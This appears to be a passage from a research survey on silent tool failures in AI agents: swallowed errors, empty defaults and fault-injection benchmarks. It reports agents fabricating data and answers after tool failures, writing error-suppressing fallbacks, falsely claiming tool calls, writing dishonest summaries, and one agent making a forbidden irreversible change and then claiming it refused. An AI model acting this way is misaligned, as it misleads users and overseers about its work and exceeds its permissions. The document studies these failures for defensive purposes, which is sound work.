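```

The scaffold's second handler, which wraps the tool, would have labeled the exception with a phrase such as "tool exception occurred due to", which a later check uses to detect failed calls. But the tool caught the exception first, so the handler never added the phrase, and the workflow moved on to its next step without a merge request.

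Each handler is reasonable by itself. The tool's author wanted the model to see the error, and the scaffold's author wanted the logs to show it. But the check recognizes only errors written in the scaffold's own wording. GitLab proposes going through the tools and making them pass their errors on.

The same thing can happen on a remote server. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes a category for servers that return a success response even though the tool failed. Other failures never produce an error for the scaffold to pass on. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes web services that return zero rows when an agent filters by a term the services don't use.

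### Errors that arrive without a cause

An error can also arrive without the information needed to act on it. Dilution is the loss of an error's cause as successive layers of software rewrap or shorten it. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, tested how much of the cause remains when a tool's error arrives from an MCP server.

Mehan drew 54 software projects at random from a public registry of MCP servers. Fifteen advertised a server that anyone could reach over the internet, and ten of these accepted a connection. Mehan then provoked 21 harmless failures by, for example, calling a tool that doesn't exist or supplying a number where the tool expects text.

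For each one, Mehan asked what a program could learn from the typed fields and what a reader could also learn from the accompanying text. Typed fields are fixed slots, such as `isError`, that software can read without interpreting language.

| What the response reveals | From typed fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 |
| Roughly what to do next | 8 | 19 |
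| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, argument or password to fix | 0 | 18 |
| Whether and when a retry is safe | 0 | 0 |

Three of the failures looked like successes to software because the error appeared only in the text. Eight carried the protocol's code for invalid parameters, but five of those were calls to tools that didn't exist and three were calls with bad arguments, so the code alone didn't show the cause.

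A language model can usually get the cause from the text. An ordinary program, such as a dashboard or an alarm, would have to interpret each server's wording. An operator who relied on the typed fields here would have missed three failures and been unable to sort the other 18 by cause.

The sample of ten servers is too small to show how common this is. Mehan also avoided overloading any server, so the failures don't include timeouts or rate limits, for which information about retries matters most. But the problem isn't limited to these servers, because the version of the protocol that Mehan examined has no standard field for the cause of a failed tool call.

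### Silent bugs in agent frameworks

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) looks for bugs in the frameworks themselves. It generates unusual inputs that a framework's documentation allows, and an expected result for each. When the actual result differs, an AI agent reads the documentation and source code, runs further tests and decides whether the framework is at fault.

Researchers found 40 previously unknown bugs in the frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Eight raised an unexpected exception, and the other 32 were silent. Developers have confirmed 30 of the 40 and fixed 26.

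In this study, a silent bug is one where the code finishes normally but does the wrong thing, whether or not a handler swallowed an error. Some of the bugs, for example, converted empty values into Python's `None`. In the orders example, this could make a region with no orders look like one that sent no answer. Fourteen of the bugs affected connections to models and outside services, and only four affected the handling of tool calls and their output.

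Long and colleagues designed their tests to expose silent failures, so the 80 percent share of silent bugs is not an estimate for frameworks in general. Four older testing programs reported no bugs in the same frameworks. Two of them discard ordinary exceptions as noise and look for hard crashes, which code written entirely in Python rarely produces.

### Crashes and silent errors in 255 bug reports

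Scaffolds that catch errors to keep agents running may replace crashes with silent mistakes. The largest relevant collection of bug reports is in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. From 32,373 reports, the researchers selected 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly.

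| Project | Silent error | Crash | Error message in the output | Retry loop | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 56 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 82 |
| Gemini CLI | 33 | 23 | 14 | 18 | 2 | 90 |
| LangChain | 5 | 37 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| CrewAI | 14 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| All four | 108 | 71 | 34 | 33 | 9 | 255 |

Silent errors were the most common symptom. They made up 68 percent of Codex's bugs, while crashes made up 2 percent. In LangChain, the shares were 11 and 79 percent. This contrast is what one would expect if silent errors were replacing crashes.

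Chen and colleagues also found that the same kind of model mistake had different effects in different harnesses. When a model supplied an unexpected value to a tool, LangChain often let the exception through, and 11 of its 12 such bugs were crashes. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model, and 13 of its 29 were retry loops. CrewAI often displayed the raw error. In one CrewAI case, the model left out the name of a coworker, and the user saw only "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'", which showed that something had failed but not that the name was missing.

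But most of Codex's silent errors didn't start with an exception. In 31 of the 56, the model ignored an instruction, and in 10 it made a false statement. In Codex issue 6562, the agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's inspection tools, cleared the network log and checked a request. The user had never given it access to those tools. No handler could have hidden an error here, because nothing ran, and the only evidence was that the harness had no record of the tool calls.

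The comparison is fairer without ignored instructions and false statements in both projects. Codex then has 15 silent errors and 2 crashes among 36 bugs, and LangChain has 4 silent errors and 36 crashes among 42. The difference in silent errors is smaller but remains. Codex's remaining bugs also include seven retry loops, seven hangs and five visible error messages, so a harness that avoids crashes doesn't necessarily fail silently. Of the 62 bugs in all four projects that began with an unexpected tool argument, only nine were silent.

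The way Chen and colleagues chose the reports limits the comparison further. They excluded failures that don't depend on the model's response, such as network problems, so they would not have counted the west server's timeout. They also set a higher minimum amount of discussion for LangChain reports than for Codex reports. And the projects serve different people. Developers connect LangChain to many different models, while OpenAI can design Codex and its models together. Almost half of LangChain's crashes occurred because a model's reply didn't fit the format the framework expected.

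Some of the reports describe a harness that swallowed a failure. When Google's model returned an empty response, Gemini CLI used to drop the user's latest message and continue as though nothing had happened. After a change, it retried the request and told the user if every attempt failed.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing three harnesses running the same models. It reports that each harness failed in a characteristic way, whichever model it ran. Goose stopped when it was stuck, so the user could see that it had failed. OpenHands kept going and either accepted plausible but wrong solutions or ran out of steps. OpenCode accepted only solutions that passed the tests, but it more often ran out of time. This is better evidence that the harness affects whether a failure is visible, though the three differ in much more than how they handle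 exceptions.

### Scripts that hide their own errors

A coding agent often writes a script and asks the scaffold to run it. The usual sign of whether a script worked is its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. Zero means success and any other number means failure. As *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026) points out, Python returns a nonzero code automatically if nothing catches an exception. A catch-all handler in the script prevents this:

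```python
total = 0
for region in ["north", "south", "west"]:
    try:
        total += sum(fetch_orders(region))
    except Exception:
        pass
print(total)        # prints 21500
```

The call for the west region times out, the handler swallows the exception, and the script prints 21500 and ends with exit code 0. A scaffold that goes by the exit code records a successful command, as it should, because the only program it ran reported success. The trace will probably contain the script, since the agent wrote it, so a careful reader could spot the handler. But nothing in the trace would show that the handler had caught anything.

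People also write programs that exit with code 0 after an error. One test for libNEGF, the quantum transport code in that paper, tried to open a file that didn't exist. The program printed an error message but exited with code 0. The physicists and engineers who wrote it discovered the broken test only when they changed the program to return a nonzero code after an error.

The shell can also lose an exit code. If an agent runs `python total.py | tail -n 5` to see only the last five lines of output, Bash by default returns the exit code of `tail`. If the Python script crashes, the whole command can still count as a success, although the error message may appear in the output.

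Some harnesses check code as the agent writes it. Fan and colleagues' harness checks each Python file after an edit and tells the model about syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. This would catch a misspelled `orders`, but the script above has none of those faults.

### Invented fallbacks in AI-written code

Several developers and researchers have noticed that coding agents tend to write such handlers. In Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), researchers built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that the application would run from start to finish.

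One of the researchers' examples is a journal app with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. When the summary failed, the agent's code caught the error and wrote it to the developer console, while the user saw a "Generating…" message that never went away. In another example, the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real password to the AI service. The call failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day. The stuck message would at least make a user suspicious, but the stock sentence is a silent default. The researchers give no rates, and they tested in November 2025, so newer models may do this more or less often.

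In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke reports the same habit in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Goedecke asked an agent to group the pages of a wiki using an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. Agents given such a task usually add a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the algorithm fails. A developer may then test the fallback without knowing it. Goedecke's plausible but untested guess is that the habit comes from reinforcement learning, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed during training.

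Some developers find this annoying enough to write rules against it. The post *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, for example, includes instructions for coding models to pass errors up to the calling code and never produce invalid defaults.

In more worrying cases, agents make up data. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that analyze climate and other earth science data. After a failed download, some of them filled variables with random numbers and gave them names that suggested scientific model output. The developers added an automatic check that stops any code with this pattern, and it has since caught real cases.

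*PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, found something similar in several tasks. The agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow performance, and then produced correctly formatted files of fabricated results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks they could not honestly complete. In three scenarios the data file was empty, and every model generated synthetic data and wrote a full report on it. One of these files had nine column headings and no rows, and the agent said it had loaded 2,400 rows.

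These benchmarks deliberately include difficult or impossible tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents invent data in everyday work. They do show that a scaffold can report every error accurately and the run can still produce a normal-looking file of invented numbers. Any later program that reads the file will process those numbers as real data.

Broader studies of AI-written code provide limited evidence about swallowed errors. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) ran an automatic checker on Java solutions that five models each wrote for 4,442 programming tasks. All three work for Sonar, the company that makes the checker. They list deficient error handling as a common problem, but most of what the checker flagged concerned maintainability, such as unused code. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4,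 are also old by now.

A test can expose a bad handler only if it makes the call fail. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured which lines of agent-written code the tests in open-source projects run. The tests missed 81 percent of the 1,356 Python lines that the researchers classed as try-catch code, and 86 percent of the Java lines in that category.

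The Java figure comes from only 43 lines. The Python figure is more reliable, but tests also missed 74 percent of the agents' method calls and 63 percent of their assignments, so error handling was only somewhat less well tested than the rest. The study doesn't compare agents with human programmers, whose tests also seldom trigger exceptions. Still, simple tests of error handlers could have prevented many of the catastrophic failures Yuan and colleagues studied, and most of the agents' handlers had no such test.

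A swallowed error might still turn up in the logs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Hassan, 2026) examined 4,550 code changes by agents in 81 open-source projects. Agents changed logging code less often than humans in 58 percent of the projects, although they wrote more of it when they did. Asking for better logging didn't help much, because agents failed to follow 67 percent of such requests. Humans made 73 percent of the later logging repairs, usually without mentioning the problem in their reviews.

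## What does a model do with a failure it can see, and with one it cannot?

When the west region's server times out, the model may receive an error message, an empty list, or a total that leaves the region out. Researchers study how these results affect the model's behavior through fault injection, in which they make a tool fail on purpose, control what the model receives, and grade what it does next.

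In *Tools Fail* (2024), an early account of the problem, Sun and colleagues argued that most tool failures come without an error signal and tested whether models could detect wrong results anyway. The models often accepted answers from a deliberately broken calculator. Later experiments gave agents longer tasks and compared failures that produced an error signal with failures that did not.

### Noticing a failure

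*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks from an existing benchmark that simulates file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar environments. The models were the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A reasoning model works through a problem at some length before it answers.

In each trial with a fault, one tool call failed once and later calls worked normally. The three loud failures were a timeout, a tool that had become unavailable, and an argument name that the tool no longer accepted. In the quiet failure, the call appeared to succeed but returned an altered value, such as a number 20 to 60 percent off or a list missing one item. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and dropped 226 in which the planned fault never occurred.

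A separate model then read what each agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The judge's input did not identify which trials contained a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
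| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

Agents noticed the three loud failures almost equally often, although each calls for a different response. They seem to have reacted to the explicit error message.

The last row shows that agents also raised false alarms, so some apparent detections of quiet failures were probably luck. If agents flag 26.8 percent of results whatever the tool returns, they really detected about 44 percent of the quiet failures and 88 percent of the loud ones. This correction is rough, but it suggests that agents missed more than half of the quiet failures.

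Kraishan also compared the state of the simulated environment at the end of each trial with its state after a run without faults. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Runs with a quiet failure matched a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, a difference well within chance. Only the unavailable tool clearly did damage, lowering the match rate to 39.9 percent.

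Quiet failures look harmless by this measure because it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user hasn't changed the account. Khurdi's benchmark had the same limitation because it scored agents by the final state of the database.

Reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no more likely to recover. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, too few to establish a general rule, and the difference in noticing was clearest in Qwen3. The judge saw only what the agent wrote after the call, so an agent that spotted the problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

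### Partial data and confident wrong answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, grades what the agent finally reports, which an overseer needs to know. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, a real database, a command line and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and a planned way around the fault.

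The researchers used nine kinds of fault. To produce a permission error, for example, they locked a file so that the operating system blocked access to it. Some faults were permanent, but temporary ones, such as timeouts, cleared on half of all retries. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An answer counted as correct even if the tested model used a workaround, and as an honest failure if the model said the data was unavailable or gave no result.

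Each of the four models completed 525 runs with a planned fault, or 2,100 in total. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
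| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded more than three times as often as the smallest Llama model, but when it failed, it stated a wrong answer about half the time. An overseer who switched from Llama to Haiku would face far fewer failures, but would have less reason to expect a warning about the rest.

The fabrication rate varied widely with the type of fault. It was highest, at 38.3 percent of runs, when the tool returned partial data, such as a file read with only some of the rows. It was 15.3 percent after a permission error, 14.7 percent after a timeout and 6.1 percent when the database was locked. Permission errors were the hardest to work around. Only 6.6 percent of those runs were correct, but 78.1 percent ended in an honest failure.

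In one run with partial data, an agent had to total the revenue in a file. The read returned half of the rows, but the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the reported figure was about a third too low. The agent had added correctly but had no basis for saying "all rows", which is the same mistake as the 21,500 in the orders example.

The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the danger. In 17 of the 324 runs assigned to partial data, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. The agent therefore received damaged data in only about two thirds of these runs.

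In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the type of fault explained 6.1 percent of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8 percent. Much of the rest must come from differences between tasks and from chance. These figures support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that the fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does.

### Silent ingestion

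When a fault was lasting, agents that kept retrying fabricated less often, even though retrying left them with fewer steps and still no answer. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for agents that repeated it once or not at all.

Their explanation, which they call silent ingestion, is that an agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it sees it, doesn't retry or flag the problem, and builds its answer on that data. In 554 of the 609 runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8 percent ended in fabrication.

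The term describes the 32,000 example well, but the retry figures are weak evidence for the mechanism. A partial result looks like a success, so an agent has little reason to repeat the call. Retrying would not have helped, because these faults returned the same damaged data every time. Agents that persist after an error may also differ from other agents in ways that make them more honest.

A better test had the agents choose each action without first writing out their reasoning. The share of correct runs barely changed, from 45.6 to 45.5 percent, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38 to 52 percent. Writing out their reasoning made these agents more likely to admit failure instead of inventing an answer.

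This may not conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues changed the instructions given to the same model, while Kraishan compared models that had been trained differently. Kraishan's reasoning models may also have noticed problems while reasoning privately and left them out of the text the judge read.

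In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that extended reasoning makes agents less likely to repeat false tool results. They planted false answers in web search results and counted how often agents repeated them. The larger of two Qwen3 models did so 75.7 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 57.7 percent with it, and the smaller model improved by a similar amount. Even with reasoning, both models repeated most of the false answers.

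A working tool can also return partial data. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool in a production system whose database held 4,772 matching documents. The tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that reads this will naturally report that 20 documents exist. When the researchers added the missing information to results like this one, agents' unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values fell by 62 to 92 percentage points.

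### Changing only what the failed call returns

Comparing a timeout with a truncated file does not isolate the effect of what the model sees, because the two faults also differ in other ways. For instance, an agent can retry a timeout. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the same call failed at the same point and stayed broken, and only the content returned to the agent varied. The agent received misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

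This is the closest available test of what a catch-all handler changes. A handler that returns an empty list replaces the explicit denial with the valid empty result and changes nothing else about the failure.

The experiment ran 27 tasks on the same four models three times each, for a total of 324 runs per payload. The last column, again calculated from the others, excludes the honest failures and shows how often an agent's stated answer was wrong.

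| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Wrong, if the agent stated an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% | 46% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% | 26% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 21% |

The empty result and the denial differ by only 3.7 percentage points (64 fabrications compared with 52). If the two payloads had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 22 percent of such experiments. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favor of the empty result to almost 10 points in favor of the denial.

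That calculation is only a guide because it treats all the runs as independent, although each task appears 12 times per payload. The experiment doesn't show that a silent empty default causes more fabrication than an explicit error, or that the two are equally safe. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points, it would have needed around 1,700 runs for each payload, about five times as many as it had.

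Partial data had a much clearer effect, leading to 19 percentage points more fabrication than a denial, with an interval of roughly 13 to 26 points. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of its runs with partial data and in none with a denial. The smallest Llama model fabricated in 37 percent of runs with partial data and 33 percent with a denial, so a clear error message did little to prevent fabrication.

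A catch-all handler can return data with or without a visible gap, depending on where it sits. In the original orders example, the model requests each region separately and receives an empty list for west, so it can see which call returned nothing. If a single tool instead loops over all the regions, catches the timeout without reporting it and returns 21,500, the model receives partial data with no visible gap, much like the agent that reported 32,000. The second handler is probably far more dangerous, even if its code is identical to the first.

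### Empty results that look like answers

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* provides an independent check, using questions that each require one exact value, such as an account balance, that only one tool can supply. The tool never returns that value, no matter how many times the agent calls it. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each kind of failure had 86 questions within the tool's scope.

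A response counted as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false excuse, such as a privacy policy that didn't exist. None of the 172 responses after an explicit server error or timeout was dishonest. When the tool reported success but returned no data, seven responses (8.1 percent) were. That is a small number, but a split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two kinds of failure had the same effect.

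The rate was highest, at 45.3 percent, when the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Corrupted text such as "#Zx!!" led to a rate of 23.3 percent. In both cases the field held other text instead of the answer, and the model often repeated that text or made up a replacement.

Truncated responses had a rate of only 3.5 percent. They broke off before the requested value, so the model could see that it was missing. In RetryRealistic, the agent that reported 32,000 had received complete, readable rows and no sign that there should have been more. The two results are compatible because missing data is much less misleading when the gap is obvious than when the remaining data gives a plausible answer.

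The same reasoning suggests that an empty result is dangerous when it is a plausible answer to the question. An agent asked whether any invoices are overdue may take an empty list to mean that none are, whereas an agent asked for a balance or a revenue total expects data, so an empty result looks odd.

The agents in *SilentProbe* used real web services that return zero rows for unfamiliar filter terms. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with such a response. The agents tried another term in only 11 of these, and none of those attempts found any data. For example, after "information security" returned nothing, agents tried "security" and then either "cybersecurity" or "infosec", depending on the run, but the service used the term "it". The agents could not learn this from an empty result, and an error listing the accepted terms would have solved the problem.

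Most answers after an empty result were at least cautious. But in nine of its ten runs with an unrecognized term, one model said that no matching records existed, and several of its answers consisted only of "0". Another model made up a figure in eight runs, including an estimate that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". An operator's choice of model can therefore matter a lot when a tool returns nothing.

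In both experiments on empty payloads, fabrication was more common than after an explicit error, by 4 and 8 percentage points. Silently returning an empty default probably increases fabrication by a few percentage points in tasks where the missing data would stand out. Neither experiment tested tasks where an empty result would be the expected answer, and the harm there could be much larger.

### Explicit and implicit failures in ToolMaze

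*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that separates whether a model can see a failure from how long the failure lasts. It contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Many tasks can be completed in several ways, so an agent may be able to switch to another tool when one fails.

In an explicit failure, the tool returns an error such as "404 not found". In an implicit failure, it returns output in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can affect only the first call or every call to the tool. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another way to complete the task, or stops when there is no other way.

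The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures for implicit failures are calculated from the published gaps.

| | Only the first call fails | Every call to the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit failure | 28% | 18% |

The gap between explicit and implicit failures averages 37 points. It is smaller for lasting failures, mainly because agents already handle lasting explicit errors badly, which leaves less room for a further drop.

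Failures that affect only the first call give the fairest comparison, because a single retry fixes them whether the agent receives an error or wrong data. Agents recovered from about four in five of these failures when they received an error, but from little more than one in four when they received wrong data.

These agents had also received a prompt that warned them about tool failures and suggested ways to recover. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when nothing failed, 49 percent after a temporary explicit error, and less than 6 percent after a temporary implicit one.

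ToolMaze doesn't test silent defaults separately. It counts any wrong data as an implicit failure, including a negative stock count, which should be easier to spot than an empty list. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents usually accept results in the expected format than of how they handle silent defaults in particular.

Larger models were better at both ordinary tasks and recovery, but the gain in recovery was smaller. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in tasks completed without faults and 5 points in recovery. This trend is tentative because it rests on six models from four companies, and the models differ in training as well as size.

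Newer models had similar difficulties in a later study, *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). The researchers reran 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with implicit failures on two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. Without the researchers' own aid, the agents completed 10.9 percent of the tasks. Extended reasoning was switched off, so the models might do better in normal use.

### Do stronger models do better?

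Most of the agents in the two main experiments ran on small or older models. The payload experiment didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026, so its exact percentages probably don't apply to them. Several other studies include stronger models, but each tests a somewhat different kind of failure.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *RITE*. They took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, stopped each at a chosen point, and gave the model either the correct next value, a plausible wrong one, or an open failure. The model then continued the task freely, and could always get the right value by calling the original tool again. In one example of a plausible wrong value, a profile tool describes a fan of local football videos as interested in "blockchain" because one video mentioned fan tokens.

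| Model | Success with the correct value | Success after an open failure | Success after a silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Range for all ten models | 71.6% to 82.7% | 50.7% to 56.4% | 27.7% to 40.3% |

Silent failures hurt the two closed models less than the other eight, but still cut their successes by about half. Open failures were less harmful for every model. Opus 4.8's success rate was only about 10 points higher after open failures than after silent ones, the smallest gap in the study, partly because its rate after open failures was tied for the lowest.

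The models identified a silent error and took some action in only 21 to 34 percent of cases. When they noticed a problem, they succeeded 66 percent of the time if they called the original tool again and 39 percent if they didn't. Some retrieved the right value and later replaced it with a guess, or added claims that the data didn't support.

The design has two weaknesses. The models were given a history that someone else's workflow had produced, and they may have relied on it more or less than on their own work. Another model graded the results.

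Yang and colleagues gave their false search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted about half of the plausible false answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time. In the wider study, some agents questioned a result in their reasoning and stated the correct value, then gave the user the false one with no warning. An overseer who reads only the final answer would not learn of the conflict.

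*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested three versions of GPT-5.6, the newest models to be tested on quiet failures. Agents had to count the catalog records that met two or three conditions, but the catalog service mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one condition, and returned a believable number marked as a success. The GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count 70.2 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 74.0 percent for seven models with downloadable weights.

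This is partly a result of the design. The response contained only the count, and repeating the query returned the same number, so an agent could not have found the fault by reading the response carefully. It would have had to run extra queries and check whether the counts added up.

Results with mathematical tools are a little more encouraging. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted tool feedback cut accuracy from 100 percent to 72.4 percent for a Claude Haiku model and to 81.5 percent for the more capable Sonnet. Each model had fewer than 30 corrupted trials, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

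The newest models may have largely solved the problem of handling failures they can detect. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on small tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Agents had to read some files, create an issue and write a report, while requests went missing or a completed change returned no confirmation. Both models finished every feasible task for which the study recorded a result. The much older GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 67 of 96 runs, 12 of which were impossible to complete.

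These tasks were easy in other ways. The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, and Gupta's scaffold already waited out rate limits and prevented duplicate changes. The agents were also told to check their work, and they could do so by looking at the files and issues. An agent adding up orders has nothing similar to check against if a tool returns 21,500 without a list of regions.

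This limit on information probably does carry over to stronger models. A better model can respond more sensibly to a timeout message, and it may be more likely to flag a region with no sales as a possible error. But no model can identify a well-disguised silent default from the result alone. It would need another source to compare the result with, or a reason to look for one.

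## Do people find out that a tool failed?

When the west region's server times out, the person responsible for the orders agent can find out from the agent's final report, the trace or an alert. Only an alert can reach someone who isn't checking for failures, and only if a developer has set one up and its message is specific enough to act on.

### Do agents admit that a tool is broken?

Some system cards, the reports AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks, include tests with broken tools. In its card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI reports that earlier models tended to invent information when a tool was unreliable. To reproduce this, the company disabled tools such as the web browser or made them return error codes, and it counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's o3 model was deceptive 61 percent of the time, compared with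 11 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The result shows that a company can train a model to report this kind of failure, but it is weaker evidence about kinds the training didn't include.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats several of these tests. The table gives the share of deceptive responses from both cards. All the models are reasoning versions.

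| What the testers did | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled tools or made them return errors | o3: 61% | GPT-5: 11% |
| Made every call to the browser return an error | GPT-5.1: 9.4% | GPT-5.2: 9.1% |
| Set coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove | o3: 47% | GPT-5: 17% |
| Set impossible coding tasks | GPT-5.1: 17.6% | GPT-5.2: 25.6% |
| Asked about an image but left it out | o3: 87% | GPT-5: 9% |
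| The same, with lenient rules for the answer's format | GPT-5.1: 34.1% | GPT-5.2: 54% |
| The same, with strict rules for the answer's format | GPT-5.1: 34.3% | GPT-5.2: 88.8% |

Progress was uneven. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.1 when the browser was broken, and it did worse on impossible coding tasks. However, OpenAI considers some of those failures harmless because the model made a real attempt at the work.

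The strict format rules matter for agents whose answers go straight into another program. Some prompts told the model to output only an integer, which left no room to say that the image was missing, and GPT-5.2 usually answered anyway. A developer who asks the orders agent for only a total may get 21,500 even if the model received a clear timeout message.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The smaller GPT-6 Luna improved less, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing nearly three times as often. OpenAI ran the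 tests without the standard instructions that its products include to discourage deception, so the products may do better.

One of Anthropic's tests is closer to an overseer's situation. The model must summarize a coding session from a transcript that contains several problems a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or unfinished features. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 27.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, and 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

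Another test requires a tool that the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that earlier models often invented both the tool call and its result, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool. Mythos Preview scored 84.8 percent on this test, compared with 61.8 percent for the best earlier model.

The newest models therefore seem to report most failures of this kind. But in all of these tests the model has evidence of the problem, because the tool returns an error, the image is absent, or the transcript contains the failed test. None of the tests covers a scaffold that converts a timeout into an empty list.

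Deception is also less common in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI used automatic monitors to check its models' reasoning in real traffic and found deception in 1.6 percent of GPT-5.2's responses, down from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1. These figures cover many kinds of deception, including false statements about which tools ran and what they returned.

### Refusals that never happened

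A final report can also be wrong about a tool that worked. One task in Khurdi's benchmark forbids the agent from making an irreversible change to a company's systems until an advisory board approves it. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval but reported that it had refused.

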